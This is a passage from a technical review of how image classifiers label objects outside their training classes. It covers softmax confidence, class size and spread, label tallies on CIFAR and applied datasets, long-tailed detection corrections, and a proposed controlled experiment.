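The hypothesis also predicts that hiding a known object will make it look unknown. Blurring the known objects reduced AUROC from 67% to 54%, close to guessing. If the hypothesis is right, training on more classes should also help, because the network learns a richer set of features. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with ten known classes from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. When they added 80 other classes to the training data, AUROC rose from 76% to 89%. They left those 80 classes out of the score and used the remaining ten, which the network had never seen, as the unknowns.

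Familiar features can also cause false acceptances. A fox has most of the features of a dog, so its feature vector may be long and point towards "dog". *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the resulting high-confidence errors a "familiarity trap". If a network has never learned to represent an object's unusual parts, those parts can't affect a familiarity score. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) added a separate score for parts of the image that the network's features leave unexplained. This reduced missed anomalies by up to 40% on some difficult tests.

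The hypothesis and the constant answer together suggest how class size could affect the labels of objects unlike any known class. If a chair activates almost nothing in the network, its label depends mostly on the biases, which may favour the class with the most training images.

### When softmax confidence falls

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, asked why softmax confidence detects unknown images as well as it does, given the theorem of Hein and colleagues. Part of their answer is that magnification is an unrealistic way to produce an unknown image, since a digit with brighter pixels is still a digit. They also split each logit into three factors (ignoring the bias):

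w_k·f = ‖w_k‖ ‖f‖ cos θ_k

The double bars denote length, and θ_k is the angle between the feature vector and the weights of class k. Confidence can fall because the feature vector is short or because it doesn't point clearly towards any class.

Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three kinds of digit and showed it images of clothing. Six example digits had feature vectors 8.1 to 10.0 long, with a highest cosine of about 0.65 and a confidence of 1.0. Four example images of clothing had shorter vectors, with lengths between 1.3 and 3.9. Three of them also had lower cosines, of 0.23 to 0.27, and lower confidences, of 0.56 to 0.68, but the fourth had a cosine of 0.58 and a confidence of 0.99. When a network trained on clothing was shown digits, two of four example digits had confidences above 0.99.

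The arrangement of the weights matters as well. In the ideal case, the weight vectors have equal lengths and even spacing, and the biases are zero. Pearce and colleagues derive an approximate formula for this case, with K classes and c as the highest cosine:

confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) e^(−‖f‖(1/(K − 1) + c)))

For one of the clothing images, with a length of 1.5 and a cosine of 0.25, the formula gives a confidence of 0.61, and the network's was actually 0.56. At length zero, the formula gives 1/K, the constant answer for equal classes.

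To test whether the arrangement of the final weights affects detection, researchers fixed those weights in advance and trained the rest of the network on three kinds of digit. With evenly spaced weights, the AUROC for detecting clothing was 98.9%. Three uneven arrangements gave 70% to 74%, even though every version classified at least 99% of the digits correctly.

Pearce and colleagues then estimated how often each kind of failure occurs. They trained networks on five image datasets and tested each one on the other four. The average AUROC was 88.4% with a softmax-based score and 92.6% with a score based on the density of the known feature vectors. They attribute the 4.2-point difference mainly to unknown images whose feature vectors lie away from the known ones but in regions of high softmax confidence. They attribute the other 7.4 points, the gap between 92.6% and a perfect score, to unknown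 images whose feature vectors overlap with those of known images. This gap may overstate the overlap, because it also includes any error caused by an inaccurate density estimate. Still, the result suggests that many confident errors involve unknown images whose feature vectors lie among the known ones, where neither the theorem about distant inputs nor the constant answer explains the label.

### Where class spread could enter

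Softmax has no term for the spread of a class. Pearce and colleagues calculated the direction of movement that raises a feature vector's uncertainty fastest. For softmax confidence, this direction depends only on the weights and the current probabilities, while for a Gaussian density it also depends on each class's covariance.

Spread could still have an indirect effect through the features that a network learns. A network may need features for many coats, ears and body shapes to recognise every breed of dog, so an unknown object would have more chances to activate a feature that counts towards "dog". This effect would follow from the familiarity hypothesis, but Dietterich and Guyer did not test for it.

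The spacing of the weights may also affect how much space each label covers. If all the weights had equal lengths and were evenly spaced, every class would cover an equal share of directions. Pearce and colleagues found approximately this arrangement in trained networks, but in networks with many classes, the weights of related classes, such as dog breeds, pointed in somewhat similar directions. Each breed therefore probably has a smaller decision region than a class without relatives, such as truck in the earlier example. Splitting "dog" into breeds instead of keeping it as one varied class could therefore change which labels cover the most space.

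Prolonged training may remove much of the spread before it reaches the final layer. *MahaVar* (2026) describes this as neural collapse, in which the feature vectors of each class move towards their mean and the means become evenly spaced. Feature vectors seem to converge to their class means even when some classes have more images than others, as they do in the simplified model of *The Exploration of Neural Collapse under Imbalanced Data* (2024). But complete collapse requires training well beyond the point where the network makes no errors on its training images, and the clusters that Pearce and colleagues plotted had not shrunk to points.

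Researchers disagree about whether tight clusters help to detect unknown images. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) argues that compact, well-separated classes generally help because they overlap less with unknown inputs. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that forcing clusters to be tighter made detection worse. Both findings are about separating known from unknown images across all classes, so they don't show whether a varied class receives more of the unknown images than a uniform one. Hein, Kang, Pearce and their colleagues didn't compare varied and uniform classes either. Their work suggests several ways that a class's spread could matter in a softmax network, but doesn't show that it does.

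## Which labels unknown images receive in practice

Counts of the labels that trained classifiers give to real photographs could test these ideas, but papers on unknown inputs rarely include them. In the papers that do, unknown images mostly receive a few labels, even when every class has the same number of training images. These labels often belong to classes that look like the unknown objects.

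### Counts from 300,000 unknown pictures

Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*, published an unusually full tally of the labels that unknown images receive. They ran 300,000 small web photographs from the TinyImages collection through networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The set excludes the known classes. They then calculated the share of pictures that received each label. They set no rejection threshold, so the tally includes pictures labelled with low confidence. They wanted these shares for a training loss that penalises the most often chosen labels more heavily.

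"Cat" received 20.4% of the unknown images and "deer" only 3.6%, even though CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in every class. An even split would give each label 10%. "Truck" came second with 16.2%, more than four times the share of "automobile", although both are road vehicles.

The skew was greater on CIFAR-100, where an even split would give each label 1% of the pictures. "Man" received the most, 7.4%, followed by "can" with 4.1% and "table" with 3.3%. "Oak tree" received 0.09%. Every class in CIFAR-100 has 500 training images, so a classifier can strongly favour some labels even when all classes have equally many training images.

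Choi and colleagues also ran the same pictures through networks trained on unequal versions of both datasets, in which the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. In the standard method for making these versions, each class in the list is smaller than the one before it by a constant factor, which gives roughly the image counts below for CIFAR-10.

| Class | Share of unknown pictures, equal classes | Training images, unequal classes | Share of unknown pictures, unequal classes |
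|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 11.5% | 5,000 | 25.0% |
| Automobile | 3.6% | 3,000 | 8.0% |
| Bird | 9.9% | 1,800 | 16.3% |
| Cat | 20.4% | 1,100 | 24.9% |
| Deer | 3.6% | 650 | 6.2% |
| Dog | 11.9% | 390 | 8.5% |
| Frog | 7.5% | 230 | 3.1% |
| Horse | 5.4% | 140 | 2.3% |
| Ship | 9.9% | 80 | 2.4% |
| Truck | 16.2% | 50 | 3.5% |

The five largest classes all received more pictures, and the five smallest all received fewer. The combined share of the largest five rose from 49% to 80%. But class size doesn't fully explain the order. "Cat" had less than a quarter as many training images as "airplane" but received about as many pictures, and it received three times as many as "automobile".

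Resemblance probably explains why a picture received one of CIFAR-100's labels for people, and class size helps to explain which one. With classes of equal size, "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman" together received 15.1% of the pictures. With unequal classes they received a similar share, 16.3%, but the split among them was very different. "Man" fell from 7.4% to 2.0% and "woman" from 2.6% to 0.04%, while "baby" rose from 1.5% to 6.2% and "boy" from 2.0% to 6.2%. The unequal dataset has roughly 455 images of babies and 300 of boys, but only about 60 of men and 5 of women.

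(The printed table for the unequal CIFAR-100 network contains an error. Ten of its figures are identical to those for the equal network, and its total comes to 104%. None of the ten is a label for a person.)

These tallies cover all the images, including those that a rejection threshold would have rejected. Applying a threshold may change the tallies, since *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (2024) reports that class frequency affects the labels of falsely accepted images but not those of correctly rejected ones.

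### The nearest training image

If resemblance explains the labels, an unknown image should often get the label of the closest training image. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories*. They left one class out of a dataset, trained a network on the rest and then showed it images from the missing class. For each of these images, they checked whether the network gave it the same label as the closest training image.

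They used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broad groups, and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They measured closeness in two ways. The first was the straight-line distance between the pixel values of two images. For the second, a separate network turned each image into a feature vector, and both the classifier and the distance measure used those vectors.

They also compared ordinary networks with adversarially robust ones, which developers train to keep the same label when an attacker changes the input slightly. The table gives the share of unknown images that received the label of their nearest training image, averaged over the missing classes. The ranges cover four versions of robust training.

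| Dataset | Even guessing | Ordinary, pixels | Robust, pixels | Ordinary, features | Robust, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11% | 49% | 52–60% | 50% | 54–67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11% | 24% | 34–37% | 82% | 82–85% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 groups | 5% | 18% | 26–29% | 66% | 71–73% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 1% | 4% | 4–6% | 12% | 13–16% |

All 80 networks gave unknown images the label of the nearest training image significantly more often than guessing uniformly at random would. The classes within each of these datasets are about equal in size, so differences in the number of training images per class can't explain the agreement. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, when distance was measured in pixel space, agreement was also generally higher for unknown images closer to the training data, as expected if nearness explains the labels. The digits showed no clear pattern of this kind.

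The higher rates for robust networks are surprising because robust training only keeps the label constant very close to each training image. Yang and colleagues measured how far an attack had to move each training image to change its label. In 186 of 190 networks, fewer than 2% of the unknown images were within that distance of their nearest training image. Robust training must therefore have changed the decision regions far beyond the area it directly controls.

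Distance in pixel space is still a weak predictor of which label an unknown image receives. Three quarters of the unknown CIFAR-10 images received a different label from their nearest training image. Pixel distance is a crude measure of likeness because a brown horse on grass can be closer to a brown truck on grass than to a white horse on sand. The match rates are much higher in feature space, partly because the separate network had already learned to place the known classes apart.

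Agreement also varied a lot with the missing class. An ordinary network gave 76% of unknown 4s the label of their nearest training image, but only 27% of unknown 1s. Yang and colleagues suggest that visual similarity may be one reason, since 4s look like 9s. If so, uniform guessing is a low baseline for the 4s, because a network that labeled most of them "9" would match the nearest image's label most of the time, even if it ignored the differences between individual 4s.

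The number and variety of a class's training images could affect the label through resemblance. Adding more dog photographs to the training data, or more varied ones, makes it more likely that the training image nearest to a photograph of a chair shows a dog.

### Plankton, surgical instruments and crops

Classifiers in scientific and medical use also tend to put unknown images under a few labels. *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) trained classifiers on three collections of plankton images and tested them on categories left out of training. The classifiers were right about 96% to 98% of the time on known categories. They assigned each unknown category mostly to one or a few known ones. In one collection, they labelled most bivalves (the group that includes mussels) as gastropods (the group that includes snails), and often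 labelled fibres as calanoid copepods, small crustaceans with long antennae.

The plankton classifiers often assigned these labels with high confidence. Average softmax confidence on unknown images ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across the three collections, and 28% to 50% of the unknown images scored above 0.90. For ecologists, the concentration of errors in one label matters as much as the number of errors, because a water sample full of bivalves would make gastropods look abundant instead of adding a few animals to every category.

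Other kinds of classifier make similar matches. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that when a network trained on CIFAR-100 mistook CIFAR-10 images for known ones, its most confident errors included labeling cars and trucks as buses and streetcars. Some of these were barely errors, because both the "automobile" class in CIFAR-10 and the "bus" class in CIFAR-100 contain many vans. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies which AI image generator made a picture. It confidently attributed pictures from some unknown generators to a known generator developed from the same original model.

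A surgical example is harder to explain by the number of training images. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a network on video frames from gallbladder operations to recognise six instruments, plus a class for frames with no instrument. They then showed it frames of robotic instruments from operations on pigs. The feature vectors of these frames clustered mainly near those of the grasper, an instrument for holding tissue. Yet graspers appeared in only 226 of the 3,863 training frames (about 6%), compared with 1,114 for one type of forceps and 1,527 for the no-instrument class.

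When the network chose "grasper", its average confidence was higher on the robotic instruments (94%) than on the original kind of video (79%). Detection methods based on probabilities or logits had an average AUROC of 34% on the robotic images, worse than guessing. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the network is biased towards "grasper" for instruments that don't clearly fit another class, but they don't say why. Some of the robotic tools may look like graspers, or graspers may vary more than the other instruments.

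Land-cover mapping studies have documented the problem for longer, but they mostly report overall accuracy. Foody trained two kinds of neural network to recognise crops in images taken from an aircraft. Including a class that the networks had not learned reduced accuracy by about 12.5%. Applying thresholds to the outputs of one of them, a radial basis function network, excluded some of the untrained cases and raised its accuracy. The overall loss of accuracy shows that the networks gave crop labels to land they had not learned to recognise, but not which crop labels that land received.

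Classes missing from the training set can cover a large share of a real region. In *Impacts of ignorance on the accuracy of image classification and thematic mapping*, Foody compared the regions in two published crop-mapping studies with a global land-cover map. Untrained classes covered about 2% of one region and 38% of the other. In the simplest case, a map's accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on known classes multiplied by the share of the region they cover. A classifier that is right 90% of the time would therefore produce a map of the second region that is only 56% correct. The map would also overstate the area of whichever crops the untrained classes were labeled as.

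Species recognition would be a good place to test for an effect of class size, because some species have far more photographs than others. In *COOD*, Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues suggest that a network may confidently put unknown species into classes with little data, which is roughly the opposite of what the size hypothesis predicts. Their experiments measure how many unknown images a system rejects, so they don't establish which classes the remaining images are put into. They tested one classifier, which covers 972 kinds of Norwegian vertebrate, on vertebrates from elsewhere. Comparing how often it gave those animals each label with the number of training photographs per species would help test whether class size has an effect.

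### Dominant labels and large decision regions

Some of the evidence about large decision regions comes from altered photographs of known objects. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, added one fixed, almost invisible pattern to ImageNet photographs, which changed the labels classifiers gave to most of them. For each class, they recorded the label that most of its altered images received, and found that many classes shared the same few "dominant labels". They hypothesise that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, but the tally doesn't measure the regions' size. Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, offer another explanation, based on their finding that such patterns push the feature vectors of different images in a common direction. A label could dominate because it lies in that direction, whatever the size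 of its region.

Classifiers also assign random noise to few classes, but not necessarily the largest ones. In *[Re] Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data* (2026), networks trained on the unequal version of CIFAR-10 labeled every pure-noise image "bird", "deer" or "frog", while they spread photographs of unknown objects from CIFAR-100 over more classes. If the networks fell back on their most common class, they would have labeled the noise "airplane". However, the training method under study adds noise images to the training data, which may have changed how the networks label noise. Still, the result suggests that researchers shouldn't substitute noise for unknown objects when they tally labels.

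### What label counts can't separate

A tally depends on the unknown images as well as on the classifier. Suppose a network labels 90% of foxes as dogs and 95% of vans as trucks. If it sees 900 foxes and 100 vans, it labels at least 810 of the 1,000 images "dog". If the same network sees 100 foxes and 900 vans, it labels at least 855 of them "truck", so the most common label changes. The 20.4% for "cat" in the equal CIFAR-10 tally could also reflect how many furry or cat-sized things the 300,000 pictures contain.

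The class with the most training images is often also the best match for an unknown image. Gutbrod and colleagues showed their surgical network 1,000 images of polyps in the bowel. It gave its "no instrument" predictions higher scores on these images than on the kind of video it was trained on. "No instrument" was the largest class in the training data, but it was also the correct label for 990 of the images.

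A pixel count by Choi and colleagues has a similar problem. They pasted cut-out objects into 10,000 street scenes and counted the labels that a 19-class network gave to the pasted pixels. "Road" and "person" each received 15.3% of the pixels and "truck" received 12.0%, while an even split would give each label 5.3%. Road covers much of a typical street photograph, so its share might come from its frequency in training or from the road around the pasted objects. But people and trucks cover much less, and sky, which is common in street photographs, received only 0.2%.

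*Text Alone Predicts Which Classes a Segmentation Readout Keeps* (2026) found the same kind of overlap in networks that label pixels using class names. Pixels that lost their correct label gathered in a few "attractor" classes. These classes tended to have names close in meaning to many others and to cover many pixels, and the researchers couldn't separate the two factors. Blocking the 12 strongest attractors recovered almost none of the lost pixels, which moved to the next most attractive names. This suggests that lost pixels will gather in other classes if the usual ones are blocked.

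Spread is the hardest explanation to check from published counts, which rarely include a measure of how much each class varies. Because the classes have equal numbers of training images, frequency can't explain the preference for "cat", but resemblance or spread could. The training images of cats may vary more in pose and background than those of deer, or the unknown images may look more like cats.

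The comparison between equal and unequal CIFAR-10 classes is better evidence that class size affects the labels than either tally alone, because both networks labelled the same pictures. But the smaller classes probably had less variety as well as fewer images, and the comparison doesn't show which of these differences changed the labels.

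## Experiments that change the size or spread of classes

Researchers can test whether class size affects the labels of unknown objects by deleting images from some classes and training the network again. The evidence on spread is much weaker than the evidence on size because spread is harder to test. Most ways of making a class more varied also change how many images it has or which features the network learns.

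Most of the experiments on class size use CIFAR10-LT, a "long-tailed" version of CIFAR-10 that has many images in some classes, called head classes, and few in others, called tail classes.

### Different errors for head and tail classes

In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested three detectors on CIFAR10-LT. They set each threshold so that the detector rejected 95% of the unknown images, then counted the labels of the other 5%. Most of these accepted images were labelled as head classes. The known images that the detectors wrongly rejected came mostly from tail classes.

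The rejected unknown images didn't lean towards the head classes. In two of the three detectors, the average probability of the predicted class was between 0.11 and 0.16 for every class, close to the minimum of 0.10 for ten classes. Training probably explains much of this, because both detectors had learned from extra images of unknown objects, with an even split between the classes as the target (a method called outlier exposure). This target works against the drift towards class frequencies that Kang and colleagues proposed. The third detector wasn't trained towards an even split, and its averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.39.

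An unequal training set also makes unknown images harder to detect overall. In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained the same methods on the equal and unequal versions of CIFAR-10 and tested them on six sets of unknown images. With softmax confidence as the score, the average AUROC fell from 85.9% to 72.3%. With outlier exposure, it fell from 96.7% to 89.9%. At a threshold that rejected 95% of the unknown images, the outlier-exposure network rejected 15% of the known images after equal training and 35% after unequal training.

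Part of this drop could come from having less training data, since CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and CIFAR10-LT only about 12,400. A milder version of CIFAR10-LT helps to separate the effect of less data from the effect of imbalance. Its largest class has 50 times as many images as its smallest, compared with 100 times in CIFAR10-LT, and it has about 14,000 images in total. Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 93.1% for outlier exposure on the milder version and 89.8% on CIFAR10-LT. Since the two training sets are similar in size, most of that difference probably comes from the imbalance.

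Wang, Zhang and colleagues also plotted the feature vectors of the outlier-exposure network. Horses and ships, which are tail classes, overlapped heavily with unknown images, while airplanes, automobiles and birds were well separated from them. This is compatible with the finding that accepted unknown images mostly have head labels, because a threshold strict enough to reject 95% of the unknown images also rejects much of the region that those images share with the tail classes. Most of the few unknown images that still pass lie among the head classes.

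The threshold can therefore favour head classes even if the network assigns head and tail labels equally often. Suppose a network gives head labels to 500 unknown images and tail labels to another 500. If images with tail labels generally score lower, the threshold might accept 40 images with head labels and only 10 with tail labels. Head classes then account for 80% of the accepted images. The count by Liu and colleagues doesn't separate this effect from a preference for head labels. However, Choi and colleagues counted labels without a threshold and found that the labels themselves shifted towards the larger classes.

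### A correction for unequal class sizes

Liu and colleagues derived a correction for detectors trained on unequal classes. Let i mean that an image x belongs to some known class. The detector estimates the probability of this, P(i|x). The classifier estimates P(y|x, i), the probability of class y if the image is known. Multiplying them gives the probability that the image belongs to known class y:

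P(y|x) = P(y|x, i) · P(i|x)

This probability would be different if all the training classes were the same size. Liu and colleagues use Bayes' rule to relate the two:

P_bal(y|x) = γ_y(x) · P(y|x) / P(y)

Here P(y) is the class's share of the training images, and dividing by it removes the advantage of a common class. For K classes, γ_y(x) is 1/K multiplied by a ratio: the density of class y at x in the equal training set, divided by its density there in the unequal one. If deleting images doesn't change what kinds of image a class contains, the ratio is 1. Adding up the probabilities of all known classes gives the corrected probability that the image is known:

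P_bal(i|x) = β(x) · P(i|x), where β(x) = Σ_y γ_y(x) · P(y|x, i) / P(y)

For an example, take a head class with 90% of the training images and a tail class with 10%, and fix γ at ½.

| Class probabilities (head, tail) | Calculation | β |
|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.05) | ½ × (0.95/0.9 + 0.05/0.1) | 0.78 |
| (0.90, 0.10) | ½ × (0.90/0.9 + 0.10/0.1) | 1.00 |
| (0.50, 0.50) | ½ × (0.50/0.9 + 0.50/0.1) | 2.78 |
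| (0.05, 0.95) | ½ × (0.05/0.9 + 0.95/0.1) | 4.78 |

If the detector gives the image in the top row a 0.6 probability of being known, the correction lowers that probability to 0.47. The correction makes the detector less likely to accept an unknown image with a confident head label and more likely to accept images that look like the tail class.

For an image with an even split, however, the same 0.6 becomes 1.67, which can't be a probability. This happens because the proof assumes that the overall density of images, P(x), stays the same when the class sizes change. It generally does change, since a collection with more ships has a higher density of ship-like images. If we drop this assumption and change only the class sizes, β multiplies the odds instead of the probability. A probability of 0.6 is odds of 1.5 to 1, which then become 4.2 to 1, or a probability of 0.81.

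An unrecognisable object might also produce an even split between the classes, and the correction would then make it look more like a known object. On CIFAR10-LT, with γ fixed at 1/10, an even split between the ten classes gives a β of about 6. The derivation also doesn't explain why unknown images get head labels. Liu and colleagues rely on earlier work for this tendency and show how it would affect the detector.

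Liu and colleagues apply the correction during training, which requires example images of unknown objects. The network's output represents the corrected probability, and the training loss uses this output divided by β. Suppose the output is 0.5. For a known image with a β of 2.78, the loss uses 0.18, so the penalty for not accepting the image more firmly rises from 0.69 to 1.71. For an unknown image with a β of 0.78, the loss uses 0.64, so the penalty for not rejecting the image more firmly rises from 0.69 to 1.03. They switch the correction off where it would reduce the penalty, as it would for an unknown image with an even split. An extra layer learns the values of γ. After training, the detector no longer needs β or γ.

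Two earlier methods address the same errors by moving the feature vectors. PASCL, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, pulls together images of the same tail class and pushes them away from unknown training images, but does neither for head classes. On CIFAR10-LT, it raised the AUROC of outlier exposure from 89.8% to 91.0%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) introduced COCL, which adds an extra class for unknown objects. It pulls tail images towards a learned centre for their class and pushes unknown images away from the head classes. Liu and colleagues combined their correction with both methods and obtained the following AUROC results.

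| Training set | PASCL | PASCL with correction | COCL | COCL with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | 91.0% | 92.9% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR100-LT | 73.3% | 74.2% | 78.3% | 78.5% |
| ImageNet-LT | 68.0% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 75.8% |

The correction added little to COCL on the two CIFAR datasets, perhaps because COCL already addresses both kinds of error. With the correction, fewer of the accepted unknown images were assigned to head classes and the detectors rejected fewer tail images, but neither imbalance disappeared.

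The gains are weak evidence for the formula itself, because they depended on learning γ. On CIFAR10-LT, a plain detector had an AUROC of 90.1%. Training with the correction, which divides by the class frequencies, lowered it to 89.8% when γ was fixed. Learning one value of γ for each class raised it to 92.0%, and letting γ vary with the image raised it to 92.2%.

These values were higher for head classes than for tail classes, which weakens the correction. Liu and colleagues suggest that deleting most of a tail class's images leaves a narrower range of images, so the network overestimates how densely the remaining kinds occur. If they are right, the tail classes in CIFAR10-LT are less varied as well as smaller.

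### Training every class to be tighter

Some training methods reduce the spread of all known classes. In *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020), Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues give each class a fixed point, or anchor, in the space of logits. With three classes, the anchors are (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). If d_j is the distance from an image's logits to the anchor of class j, the loss for an image of class y is:

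L = ln(1 + Σ_{j≠y} e^(d_y − d_j)) + 0.1 d_y

The first term is small when the image is much closer to its own anchor than to the others. The second penalises any remaining distance to its own anchor, which makes the class tighter.

The method turns the distances into class probabilities, with higher probabilities for closer anchors. It then multiplies each distance by one minus the corresponding probability, takes the smallest product as the image's score, and rejects the image if the score exceeds a threshold. An unknown image whose logits are all zero is 10 units from every anchor and scores 6.7. But an unknown image with logits (30, 0, 0) scores only 0.0004, because it is much closer to one anchor than to the others, even though that anchor is 20 units away. The rule is therefore better at catching unknown images with short logit vectors than those with long ones.

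Miller and colleagues compared their method with published results for ordinary softmax classifiers. With six CIFAR-10 classes as known and four as unknown, their method raised AUROC from 67.7% to 80.1%. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it raised AUROC from 57.7% to 76.0%. They also measured how much known and unknown images overlapped in their distance from the nearest class centre, on a scale where 1 means complete overlap. On CIFAR-10, the overlap fell from 0.946 with ordinary training to 0.868 with their method.

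*Understanding Open-Set Recognition by Jacobian Norm of Representation* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason why such training might help. The Jacobian norm measures how fast the feature vector changes when the pixels change slightly. In a simple example, a picture has one pixel and the network computes one feature from it. The feature is 0 for pixel values from 0 to 1, which are class A, and 10 for values from 3 to 4, which are class B. The slope is zero within each class, but between 1 and 3 the feature has to climb by 10, so the slope there averages 5. If training moves the features of the two classes twice as far apart, that average doubles to 10.

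Park and colleagues prove a similar result for real networks, under assumptions about how training affects the paths between classes. Pulling a class together reduces the norm inside it, and pushing classes apart increases the total norm outside them. They argue that this difference helps separate known from unknown images, but describe it as only one of several factors. Some unknown images may fall where the features hardly change. In their experiments, training raised the norm for both known and unknown images, but more for the unknown ones.

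They also designed a loss that pushes classes apart more strongly. With the same network and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), it raised AUROC by 0 to 1.7 points over ordinary training on five tests. Other improvements to training can matter more. Park and colleagues cite an ordinary softmax classifier that reached 82.6% on TinyImageNet with strong data augmentation, compared with 76.0% for Class Anchor Clustering.

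Gains like these don't show that the most varied class receives the most unknown images. Suppose 200 of 1,000 unknown images pass the threshold, and most of them look like vehicles, so 140 are labeled as trucks and 60 as dogs, even though dog is the more varied class. If training that tightens the classes halves both numbers, detection improves, but truck receives most of the accepted images both before and after. Neither study counted how many accepted unknown images received each label. Both methods also move the classes further apart while tightening them, so even the overall gain may not come from reduced spread.

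### Merging narrow classes into a broad one

Researchers can also make a class more varied by putting several narrow classes under one label. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained one network on 100 separate dog breeds from ImageNet. They trained another with those breeds merged into a single class, "dog", alongside 99 classes of other things. They tested both networks on 26 new breeds and on 20 new kinds of object other than dogs, using softmax confidence as the score and AUROC as the measure of performance.

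| Unknown images | Breeds merged, plus 99 other classes | 100 separate breeds |
|---|---|---|
| New dog breeds | 51% | 74% |
| New non-dog classes | 81% | 95% |

The network with the merged class could hardly distinguish new breeds from the dogs in its training set. Long and colleagues argue that a classifier learns to respond mainly to differences between its known classes. They prove this for a simple linear model, in which training shrinks the weights to zero along directions where the class means don't differ. Training therefore does little to make a network represent the differences between breeds when they all share one label.

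The broad class absorbed the new breeds in one sense, but "dog" is the correct label for a new breed of dog. The result therefore gives little evidence of how the classifier would label a chair.

The results for non-dog objects are more relevant to the question, but the two networks had different known classes. A chair could resemble one of the 99 other classes in the merged network, while all of the breed network's classes were dogs. The merged dog class also had far more images than any other. Long and colleagues describe no step to reduce its size, so its 100 breeds, out of 199 original ImageNet classes, would make up about half of the training images. They measured only how well the networks separated known from unknown images, not how many unknown images were labeled "dog".

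Merging classes may not even produce a wide spread in feature space. When Long and colleagues plotted the merged network's feature vectors, the dogs clustered together with no clear separation between breeds. A class can therefore contain very different animals and still have fairly similar feature vectors.

One experiment came closer to a controlled comparison by replacing the labels of all ImageNet images with broader parent categories. The images stayed the same, but detection of unknown images became worse overall. However, the relabeling merged classes throughout the dataset and made some labels much more common than others, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of one broad class.

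*The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) describes a similar comparison on known images, where the task was to tell apart two broad classes, each made up of four narrower ones. Training with the narrow labels gave higher accuracy than training with the broad ones when there were few training images, but lower accuracy when there were many. Because changing the labels can change what a network learns even when the images stay the same, a test of spread should keep the labels fixed and vary the images within one class.

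### A test with fixed image counts

A brief search found no experiments that merged classes while holding the number of images in each class fixed, then counted the labels the classifier gave to unknown images. ImageNet would suit such a test because it has well over 100 dog breeds that could be merged, with up to about 1,300 training images for each.

Researchers could train a classifier on ten classes. Nine would keep the same 600 images each, while the tenth, dog, would have four versions, with every image labeled "dog" rather than by breed. The table gives the share of unknown images that the classifier should label "dog" if only the number of dog training images matters, or if only their variety does.

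| Dog images | Breeds | If only number matters | If only variety matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | low | low |
| 300 | 100 | low | high |
| 1,200 | 1 | high | low |
| 1,200 | 100 | high | high |

The researchers would show all four classifiers the same photographs of chairs, bottles and other objects outside the ten classes, and count the "dog" labels with and without a rejection threshold. They would also need to repeat the one-breed versions with many breeds, in case one breed happens to resemble the unknown objects. They would measure the variance of the dogs' feature vectors to check whether the 100-breed class remained more varied after training.

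More varied dog photographs are also more likely to include a close match for a given chair, so the researchers would need to check the effect of resemblance separately. They could compare chairs whose nearest dog photograph is about equally close in the one-breed and 100-breed versions. If the 100-breed classifier still labeled those chairs "dog" more often, resemblance to a single photograph would not explain the difference.

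A check that takes less computation would use existing networks. Researchers could measure the feature variance of each class in CIFAR-100, where every class has the same number of images, and compare it with the share of unknown images assigned to that class. Resemblance could still explain a correlation, since a varied class such as "table" may look more like the objects in ordinary photographs than "oak tree" does.

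## Rejection with one confidence threshold

A rejection threshold can stop a classifier from giving an unknown object any of its known labels. The simplest systems use one score and the same threshold for every class. Developers can add these systems to a trained network, and most need no examples of unknown objects. But when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known objects, most of these systems also accept more than half of the unknown objects in carefully checked test images.

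### Three scores from the same logits

The most common scores come straight from the logits. If z_k is the logit for class k and z_max is the highest logit, they are:

softmax confidence = e^(z_max) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

maximum logit = z_max

energy score = ln Σ_k e^(z_k)

A higher score means the image is more likely to be known. For the chair from the worked example, the exponentials of the logits add up to 19.41, so the energy score is ln 19.41 = 2.97. The table gives all three scores for the chair and two more images with invented logits.

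| Image | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | (1.6, 2.6, 0.0) | 0.69 | 2.6 | 2.97 |
| Fluffy dog that looks like a cat | (7.0, 7.2, 0.0) | 0.55 | 7.2 | 7.80 |
| Fox | (5.0, 9.0, 0.0) | 0.98 | 9.0 | 9.02 |

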